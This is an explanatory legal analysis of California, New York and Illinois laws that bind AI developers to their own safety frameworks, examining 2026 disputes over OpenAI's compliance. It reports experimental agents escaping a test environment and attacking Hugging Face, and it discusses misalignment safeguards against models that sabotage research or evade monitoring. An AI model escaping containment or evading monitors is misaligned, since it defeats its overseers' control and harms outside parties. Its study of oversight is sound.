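# Interpreting an AI Safety Framework and Reviewing the Developer's Risk Judgments Under It

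## The duty to follow a self-written safety framework

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its models for catastrophic dangers, how it will decide whether a model has become dangerous, and what precautions it will then take. The leading developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily, but three US states have since given them legal force. California's law came first and took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have passed close copies, which require developers to follow their frameworks starting in 2027 and 2028, respectively.

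The states left the writing of safety rules to the companies. Each law requires the largest developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, and lets the state's attorney general (its chief legal officer) sue a developer that breaks its own rules. The adherence duty is the obligation to comply with one's own published framework.

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes a dilemma for policymakers: if they act too early, they may lock in bad policy, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. California's lawmakers responded to this dilemma by trusting the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk practices, and by giving public bodies ways to check them. It is harder to decide how much those bodies should trust a company's judgment when they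 check its practices, and the question becomes pressing when a developer and the state disagree about what the same test results show.

### Who owes the duty

The three laws share their definitions almost word for word. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later training that adjusts the finished model. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

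Only large frontier developers have a legal duty to follow the safety frameworks they write. A hospital that runs a chatbot on another company's model does not have this duty, and neither does a software firm that builds a product on one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that such companies are not frontier developers.

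The frameworks concern catastrophic risk, which the legislatures defined more narrowly than ordinary speech would. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that the developer's work on a model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. And the incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Danger from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere does not count. (This last exclusion makes testing harder than it sounds, because a tester who wants to measure the statutory risk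 has to work out what the model adds to a library and a search engine.)

### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

One invented example can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Suppose a framework says that if a model could enable a person with undergraduate training in biology to make a known biological weapon, the developer will not release the model until filters are in place to block such help.

The first half of the rule states a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards, and the second half names the safeguard. Safeguards, which the statutes call "mitigations", are precautions against a model's dangerous abilities. Besides filters, they can include limits on who may use a model and tighter security to keep thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

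Developers run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to find out whether it has reached a threshold. Nobody can test the threshold in the example directly, because that would mean giving the model to biology graduates and seeing whether they produced a weapon. Developers therefore run proxy evaluations, in which they test something they can measure and treat the result as a stand-in. A developer might ask the model a few hundred questions about failed laboratory procedures, or ask virologists to read the model's instructions and estimate whether they would work.

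Now suppose the model beats most specialists on the questions, but three of the five virologists think its instructions would fail in a real laboratory. The scores alone are not enough to determine whether the model has reached the threshold, so somebody at the company has to weigh them against the experts' doubts and decide what the model can do. That decision is the developer's risk judgment. If the developer judges that the model has not reached the threshold, it releases the model without the filters, and in doing so either complies with its framework or breaks it.

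### The text of SB 53

The core of the California law is section 22757.12(a) of the state's Business and Professions Code. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, the statutory name for a safety framework. These are separate duties. A developer fails to implement its framework if it publishes the document but never hires anyone to run the tests, and it fails to comply if it runs every test but then releases a model without the safeguards the framework requires.

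The same provision lists ten topics for the framework, three of which bear directly on risk judgments. Under item 2, the developer describes how it defines its thresholds, which may have several tiers, and how it assesses whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Item 3 covers the mitigations the developer applies in light of those assessments. Item 4 covers how the developer reviews the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

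The act lists ten topics a framework must address but sets no capability threshold, compulsory test or minimum safeguard, so what a developer must do to follow its framework varies from company to company. Two developers with equally capable models may owe different precautions because one wrote a stricter framework. Precise commitments also give the Attorney General more to sue over than general ones, which gives developers a reason to be vague under a law meant to draw information out. The list of topics partly offsets this incentive, because a developer whose framework skips one has arguably failed to publish a compliant document, which is also a violation.

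The legislature plainly accepted that developers would exercise judgment when it used words such as "assess", "could pose" and "adequacy". It did not settle whose judgment prevails in court.

A developer may change its framework, which it must review at least once a year. After a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Until it does, the public version can differ from the working version, and the act has no rule on which one binds the developer. The act also does not make amendments retroactive, so anyone alleging a breach must first establish which text was in force when the developer acted. The published text may also have gaps, because developers can redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

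Some of the evidence is also public. A large frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report summarizes the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps the developer took to fulfill its framework. Outsiders can compare the report with the framework and look for mismatches, but the developer writes both documents, and a summary of a test provides much less evidence than the test itself.

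Under Section 22757.15, a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share, so a public finding of breach may well worry them more than the fine.

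The legislature did not define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether a developer that releases one model with two safeguards missing has committed one or two. The section also does not require that the developer broke its framework intentionally or carelessly, and it has no exemption for reasonable good faith, unlike the act's separate ban on misleading statements. Read literally, the section could make an honest mistake about a model's abilities a violation, and the developer's honesty would affect only the size of the penalty. It is uncertain whether a court would read the section that literally.

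The act also gives no agency the power to approve a framework or issue rules on how to read one. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General make rules about key definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but the final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. The first binding reading of a developer's framework in California would therefore have to come from a judge. The legislature instructed courts to construe the act liberally to serve its purposes, but it is far from clear that this instruction extends to a document written by a private company.

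SB 53 is a lighter law than its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would also have set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. SB 53 has none of these provisions and no general ban on releasing a dangerous model, so it relies more on the adherence duty. A developer that releases such a model breaks that duty only if the release was contrary to its own framework.

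### New York and Illinois

The other two states copied California's design closely enough that *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three laws in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws' rules on adherence and penalties differ mainly in their dates and in how much a repeat offender pays.

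| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence duty | Write, implement, comply with and publish a framework | The same, and the framework must describe each topic "in detail" | The same as California |
| Who can sue for a breach | The Attorney General only | The Attorney General; no private lawsuits | The Attorney General only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
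| Adherence duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |

Many summaries of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, describe a version that has since been replaced. The governor signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, after negotiating a follow-up bill to amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the main changes. Penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. A revenue test identical to California's replaced the old test for a large developer,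 which was based on computing. The amendment also delayed enforcement until January 2027.

The original bill also prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", whatever its own documents said. The new article drops that ban, as a result of which New York now resembles California in this respect. In a compliance dispute, the developer's own framework is therefore the closest thing in the act to a standard for whether a release was safe enough.

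The final wording is in the state's official code, where *§ 1427. Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026) sets out the penalties and rules out private lawsuits. Unlike California, New York creates an office within its Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to carry out the act. The office might use that power to specify how much detail a framework needs, but it is less clear that it could tell a developer what the developer's own words mean.

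Illinois became the third state to pass such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The act as a whole takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports, but the section containing the duty to follow the framework applies only from January 1, 2028, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A requirement for annual independent audits, which neither of the other two states has, begins the same day.

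The Illinois penalty section has no such delay. A developer that already has a framework because California requires one could in theory face the argument that Illinois may fine it during 2027 for departing from that framework. The argument looks weak, because the penalty would then apply a year before the duty does. Someone would still have to decide the question, though, and evidence about any particular model would not help them.

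### Questions of law, questions of fact, and mixed questions

Lawyers sort the questions in a case by type because the type often determines who answers a question and how closely a reviewing court checks the answer. The Illinois puzzle is a question of law because it concerns what a text means, and the answer will be the same for every developer.

A lease that requires a tenant to keep the house in good repair illustrates the other kinds of question. Whether "the house" includes the garden wall is usually a question of law, and the answer applies to anyone who signs the same lease. When a gutter came loose and whether the tenant knew are questions of fact, because they concern what happened. Once the court has settled these questions, it still has to decide whether a house with one loose gutter is in good repair. This is a mixed question of law and fact, because it concerns whether established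 facts satisfy a legal standard.

The invented biology rule raises the same three kinds of question. One question of meaning is whether "enable" covers help that only speeds up work the person could have done alone. Another is whether "release" includes giving the model to the company's own staff. The questions of historical fact are which tests the developer ran, what the model scored, and who approved the release and when. The mixed question is whether the model "could enable" an undergraduate to make a weapon, given those scores and the fact that those virologists were unconvinced.

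The comparison makes the framework look easier to apply than it is, though. People can check a gutter by looking at it, but they can't tell that way whether a model could enable a weapon. The mixed question therefore includes a scientific estimate, which competent people may make differently.

The remaining two terms describe how one decision-maker treats another's decision. If a student disputes an exam grade, the school might have a second teacher mark the paper from scratch, ignoring the first grade. This is independent review, which lawyers call "de novo" review. Under deference, the second teacher would change the grade only if it was clearly wrong, so it could stand even if the second teacher would have given a different one. Deference can be stronger or weaker, depending on whether the earlier decision must be clearly wrong, unreasonable or unsupported by evidence before the reviewer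 may change it.

Courts developed these ideas mostly for appeal courts checking trial courts and for courts checking government agencies. A lawsuit over a safety framework does not fit either relationship well. The Attorney General would bring it in a trial court, before any judge had ruled, so the earlier decision under review would be the developer's own risk judgment. If the court deferred to that judgment, it would be giving weight to the defendant's view on the point in dispute, even though the defendant stands to pay the penalty. If it gave no deference, a judge who may know little about virology would have to decide afresh what a few hundred test questions show about a model. None of the three statutes specifies how much deference a court should give.

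How uncomfortable that choice is depends on what the two sides disagree about, which an accusation that a developer "broke its own framework" can leave unclear. Critics made that accusation against OpenAI in 2026 over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Any such accusation can raise two questions. The question of interpretation is what the provision means for every model it covers. The question of application is whether the developer, given that meaning, applied the provision correctly to what it knew about this model.

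## Three disputes over OpenAI's compliance in 2026

Three disputes arose in 2026 over whether OpenAI had followed its own safety documents. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, started one in February over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and another in September over ratings missing from OpenAI's safety reports. California's Attorney General started the third in November by suing the company over its testing practices.

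### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

When OpenAI releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's safety tests. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. High is a capability threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's safety framework at the time. A model reaches this threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

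OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. It ran three proxy evaluations: a set of hacking puzzles, a set of real flaws in web applications, and 15 simulated network scenarios in which the model had to plan and carry out a complete intrusion. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the company's marks on all three, and it completed 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model. OpenAI considered such results necessary but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defenses and monitoring of a hardened target. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested the model on a separate set of multi-stage scenarios, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI could not rule out High capability, so it treated the model as High as a precaution.

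The Midas Project based its accusation on that classification. OpenAI's framework has a table that lists each capability threshold with its associated risk and safeguards. For High cybersecurity capability, the table requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI uses a model widely inside the company, and it refers to an appendix for details. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, and these safeguards should stop it from, for example, sabotaging research or disabling the systems that monitor it.

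The Midas Project argues that High cybersecurity capability is enough to trigger the item. OpenAI had classified the model as High, so under this reading the model needed the safeguards. The group alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place and had therefore violated SB 53, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

OpenAI's reading depends on the risks column, where the company described two dangers. One is that the model could help attackers carry out more attacks. The other, introduced with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", is that a model able to bypass OpenAI's internal controls could undermine the company's efforts to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack without human direction.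 OpenAI says the misalignment safeguards are for models with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and it believes GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

OpenAI also acknowledged in a system card note that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that High cybersecurity capability alone was enough. It promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in later versions.

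The two readings have different consequences depending on what the model could do:

| | The model had long-range autonomy | The model lacked long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Midas Project's reading:** High cybersecurity capability is enough | OpenAI needed the safeguards | OpenAI needed the safeguards |
| **OpenAI's reading:** the model must have both capabilities | OpenAI needed the safeguards | OpenAI did not need the safeguards |

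If the Midas Project is right about the meaning, autonomy does not affect whether OpenAI needed the safeguards, and a court could decide that point without expert testimony on AI. Autonomy decides the case if OpenAI is right. The two sides could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether OpenAI broke its framework.

### What the text supports

OpenAI's reading has more support than its critics allow. The column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a particular risk. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it chooses safeguards by first identifying plausible ways a risk could arise and then finding measures to address them. Under that approach, it would make little sense to require protection against a danger the model cannot pose.

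But the item on misalignment already contains one condition, "for large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could have added autonomy as another. The appendix that the item cites also fits the Midas Project's reading better. It lists several ways for OpenAI to show that it has dealt with the risk of a misaligned model, and the first is to show that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. On OpenAI's reading, this option would be almost useless for a model with High cybersecurity capability, because a model without autonomy would never have needed the safeguards.

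Each side can also cite the framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy. There, OpenAI says that, as a "potential response", it will require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any area it tracks. Taken literally, the sentence makes High capability alone enough to require the report, as the Midas Project argues. But OpenAI put the sentence in an entry about autonomy, perhaps because it assumed that the model would have long-range autonomy too.

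The text seems to favor the Midas Project, though not overwhelmingly. Several critics go further. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also called the passage unambiguous in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler did too. The Midas Project added that if the rules really were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before it released the model.

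All of this concerns what the framework means, so the answer doesn't depend on what GPT-5.3-Codex can do and would be the same for the next model with High cybersecurity capability.

### The evidence on autonomy

On OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. A company spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated it in proxy evaluations and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The group consists of OpenAI leaders who review test results and recommend what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and makes the final decisions, so the group's agreement is evidence of what the company's experts thought, but not an outside check.

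OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it lacked robust evaluations and settled thresholds for long-range autonomy, and said it "had to lean on proxy evaluations". It named one, Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. A good score shows skill at such tasks but is weak evidence that the model could complete a cyberattack alone, which under the framework's definition may include deceiving people. A mediocre score would not rule out that ability either.

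The critics pointed to evidence that the model was more autonomous than OpenAI suggested. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Mowshowitz reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on the second version of Terminal-Bench, compared with 64% for its predecessor. He also observed that OpenAI emphasized in its marketing how independently the model could work.

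OpenAI's system card contains some of the best evidence for the critics. In one simulated network, the model had to control another machine through an unreliable connection, which took long trial and error. OpenAI wrote that no earlier model had managed this reliably, and it described the results across all the simulations as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tested the model before release, found that the model was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis.

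Other results suggest the opposite. The model failed the hardest scenarios, which involved evading defenses and interfering with network infrastructure. In Irregular's tests, it often stopped to ask for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions, and the testers had to tell it to continue. A model that needs such prompting doesn't seem capable of running a long attack alone. An attacker could presumably automate the prompting, though, and OpenAI's definition leaves open whether that would count as human direction.

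The evidence shows that the model had become more autonomous. Whether it had become autonomous enough is a risk judgment, and informed people with the same results could disagree about it.

### A second question of meaning

OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence that the model had it. Mowshowitz praised the cybersecurity decision and argued that OpenAI should likewise have to assume the model had long-range autonomy unless it could show that the model did not.

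If he is right, OpenAI would have broken its framework even on its own reading of the safeguards item, and nobody would have to work out how autonomous the model was. But the argument depends on a rule for doubtful results, and the Preparedness Framework contains no general rule that a model has crossed a threshold whenever OpenAI cannot rule that out. OpenAI regards a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do and says it takes this uncertainty into account in its assessments, but it does not specify how much uncertainty is too much. The framework also sets High and Critical levels for cybersecurity but not for long-range autonomy, because OpenAI listed autonomy only as an area for further research.

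Mowshowitz also slightly overstates OpenAI's admission. He writes that the company admits it cannot rule out High autonomy. That may be easy to infer from the system card, but OpenAI says there only that it lacks both evidence of the capability and a robust way to measure it.

### What the safeguards would have involved

The appendix also complicates the top row of the table. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI needed safeguards regardless of the model's autonomy, but it could still have met the requirement by establishing that the model could not act autonomously. The scientific question of whether the model could do so would then arise at a later stage, and on terms less favorable to OpenAI, because the company would have to show that the capability was absent. The evidence OpenAI describes in the appendix is an evaluation of long-range autonomy, and it did not have a robust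 one.

Another option in the appendix is reliable oversight, meaning that people or other AI systems detect harmful actions and prevent them. OpenAI had been monitoring its internally deployed models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it checked what a model had done and could not stop it in time. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. It argued instead that the monitoring gave some sign that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. That might support another option, showing that the model's values are sound, but OpenAI did not claim to have met the framework's standard this way.

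Several historical facts are also missing from the public record. The item applies to large-scale use inside OpenAI, so the relevant date is when that use began, possibly well before the public release. OpenAI has said that its Codex team used early versions to debug the model's own training, but it hasn't said how many employees used the model or from when. Use that ended before January 1, 2026 would fall outside SB 53. A court would also want to know what evidence the Safety Advisory Group saw about autonomy, and whether it reached its view before the internal use began or only after the Midas Project complained. The court could settle these points from documents and witnesses, without expertise in cybersecurity.

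No regulator has publicly settled any of these disputes. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model is released.

### Which document bound OpenAI in February

The dispute has legal consequences under the adherence duty only if the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53. The document's text does not settle this, because OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, months before California enacted the law. OpenAI expressly named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its SB 53 framework when it published that document on May 28, 2026, and does not appear to have named one before then.

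The Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate in February. It covered thresholds, tests, safeguards and the people responsible for decisions, and OpenAI defended itself by disputing what the framework meant, without suggesting that it was the wrong document. The fit was imperfect, however, because OpenAI wrote the framework for harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas the statutory definition starts at 50 people or $1 billion.

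OpenAI would gain little by arguing that the Preparedness Framework did not count as its required framework. The duty to publish one began on January 1, so the company would have to point to another published document or admit that it had gone almost five months without one, which would be a separate violation.

The position after May is different. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and says the new document applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations. OpenAI did not carry over the item on misalignment safeguards. In the new framework it promises only "appropriate" measures, tailored to a model's capability and deployment. A critic could point out that OpenAI also wrote that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", which might make the older one part of the binding framework.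 That argument might succeed, but it has to overcome OpenAI's plain statement that the new document is the one for California.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement, according to Gallagher. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate, much less detailed document to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment.

The choice of document could have mattered as early as July, when OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and attacked another company. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Even if they were right, OpenAI may no longer have had a legal duty to follow the document it breached.

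### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's September accusation concerned the new framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group alleged OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by publishing no risk tiers for the models it had released since May. The releases were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

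A risk tier is a rating from one to three for how dangerous a model's capabilities are in one area. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI discusses four areas: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control if, among other things, it can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. Forlini found no mention of the tiers in the system cards for the three releases.

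Anyone can confirm the omission by reading the cards. Whether it breaks the framework depends on what OpenAI promised, which is less definite than the accusation suggests. OpenAI says it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". Because it considers its approach to manipulation exploratory, it defines tiers for only the other three areas, so it could not have given a model a tier for manipulation. It also describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, though still in use.

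OpenAI promises to document the results of its assessments in a model report, which it equates with the transparency report that SB 53 requires, and to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere when a model launches. It never expressly promises to publish the tiers. The Midas Project can argue that the tier is the main result of an assessment, so a report without it omits the most important detail. OpenAI can argue that "details" leaves it free to choose which ones to publish.

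The company's answer in September was more general. A spokesperson told Forlini that OpenAI was confident in its compliance and shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. The spokesperson also said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of OpenAI's approach, and that the newer document explained how the company's practices fitted particular legal requirements. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the highest level, in cybersecurity.

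This answer works better for cyber and for biological and chemical weapons than for loss of control. OpenAI's description of the third cyber tier is almost word for word its older definition of Critical, so a reader who knows that Astra is Critical can work out the tier. The second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons correspond to the older High and Critical levels in the same way. But the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating for loss of control, as the Midas Project pointed out, so a reader cannot work out how OpenAI rated that risk from the older classifications.

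The most important unknown is whether OpenAI assigned the tiers internally and left them out of its reports, or never assigned them. If it assigned them, the dispute is about what its promise to publish means. If it didn't, it may also have failed to carry out the assessment described in its framework, where it says it reviews the tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's internal records would show which happened, and the Attorney General could demand them.

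This dispute requires very little technical judgment. A court could decide what "details of these assessments" includes without forming a view about how dangerous Astra is. The words "appropriate and practicable" could require some technical judgment if OpenAI argued that nobody could yet estimate a model's tier for loss of control. OpenAI would then have to explain why it wrote, in the same document, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from that risk.

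The possible penalty depends on how a court counts violations. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, OpenAI could owe $3 million if the court counted one violation for each of the three releases, or $9 million if it counted three per release, one for each area with defined tiers.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit concerns the July incident, in which experimental AI agents escaped a research environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the complaint, as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told the state's investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

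California's AI safety lawsuit against OpenAI does not appear to include a claim under SB 53, although the company owes that law's adherence duty. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance. The complaint's introduction does not mention SB 53, and Xinhua reports no claim under it. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, while the nuisance claim concerns interference with rights that a whole community shares.

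The Attorney General could still bring SB 53 into the case by arguing that a breach of it was one of the "unlawful" practices, since California courts let a plaintiff prove such a practice by showing a breach of another statute. Private plaintiffs cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, but in November 2026 some sued five AI developers under the Unfair Competition Law too.

The Attorney General's choice of law changes what he can win. He seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so he would need to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. He also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models could matter much more than the penalties.

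The allegation closest to the adherence duty is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That phrase covers more than the published framework that SB 53 makes binding. It could include the Preparedness Framework, unpublished security rules, or instructions to particular research teams. The introduction does not identify the policies OpenAI allegedly broke, so there is no text to interpret until the Attorney General names them.

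The Attorney General could perhaps have based a claim on the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published two months before the incident. In its list of security measures, OpenAI wrote that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolated environments with limited outgoing connections. A court would have to decide whether this statement promises that the isolation will hold or only describes how OpenAI sets up its systems. It would also have to decide whether the statement covers experimental models, because OpenAI limited the framework's risk assessments to models it had deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally. These uncertainties may help explain why he chose broader laws, though he has not given a reason.

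Much of the rest of the case depends on what happened. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. If employees saw the signs and carried on, the state has evidence of a knowing decision, but if nobody looked, the evidence is of poor monitoring. The number of incidents and what OpenAI told the public about them are also questions of fact. The Attorney General says the company obstructed his efforts to find out, responding to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

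The claim that OpenAI misled the public also requires interpretation, but of public assurances rather than a framework. OpenAI had said it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, and a court would have to decide what those statements would lead people to believe.

These questions rest on OpenAI's risk judgment that its test environment was secure enough for models with advanced hacking abilities and with some of their usual safeguards removed. The Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The escape proves that the environment was not secure enough, whereas nobody had comparable proof about GPT-5.3-Codex in February. But it does not prove that the judgment was unreasonable when OpenAI made it. To prove that, the state needs the earlier warning signs.

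OpenAI disputes that it was reckless. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with the Attorney General's office. Other laboratories' difficulties might help OpenAI show that its risk judgment was reasonable for the industry at the time, but they would not excuse it from following a specific internal policy. News outlets had reported no ruling in the case by early December 2026.

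## The steps from a framework's words to a finding of breach

A court has to settle six questions before it can conclude from a result such as "the model completed 45% of the tasks" that the developer broke its framework. A mistake about any one of them can produce the wrong verdict.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which text was in force | The developer's documents and their dates | One version of one document | The accuser quotes a voluntary policy or a later version |
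| 2. What the text means | The wording, definitions and context | A rule that covers every model | The court picks the wrong sense of a word, or reads a technical term as a layperson would |
| 3. Which tests the developer ran and what they scored | Logs, reports and witnesses | A record of what happened | Records are missing, or a summary omits some of the runs |
| 4. What the scores show about the model's real ability | That record and expert opinion | An estimate of what the model can do | The test was too small, too easy or too unlike the real task |
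| 5. Whether that ability meets the provision | The rule and the estimate | A decision on whether the model needed safeguards | The court mistakes a close call for an obvious one |
| 6. Whether the required safeguards were in place | The list of safeguards and evidence about them | Breach or no breach | A safeguard existed on paper but did not work, or came too late |

The court doesn't have to take the steps in this order. If the records show that every safeguard was in place and working, the developer did not breach the safeguards provision, and the court doesn't have to decide how dangerous the model was. Some promises also concern only the developer's conduct. A developer that promised to test its models every three months and skipped a round has broken that promise, regardless of what the models can do.

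### Finding the right text

An accusation of breach can fail before anyone looks at a test result if the broken promise is not in the document that the adherence duty covers. For example, if Anthropic broke a promise that is in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy but not in its SB 53 document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, it would not breach that duty, however serious the lapse.

A reviewer needs to know a framework's date as well as its title, because the text changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, the fifth version to take effect in under five months. Anthropic reworded its capability threshold for automated AI research in April and revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. The same model with the same scores could therefore have been above a threshold in March and below it in June, or the reverse. Axios'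 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

Developers also publish safety rules that are not yet part of any framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on September 28, 2026, gives guidelines for the safety documentation the company thinks should be in place before certain frontier training runs continue. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify these guidelines. An accuser who relied on them alone would have trouble showing that they were part of the document SB 53 makes binding.

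### Ambiguity and vagueness

Once the court has the right text, the wording may be ambiguous or vague, and these problems call for different work. Solum (2010), in *The Interpretation-Construction Distinction*, gives an example of each. "Cool" is ambiguous because it has several distinct meanings, including cold and stylish. "Tall" is vague because it has borderline cases, such as an American man of five feet eleven, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall.

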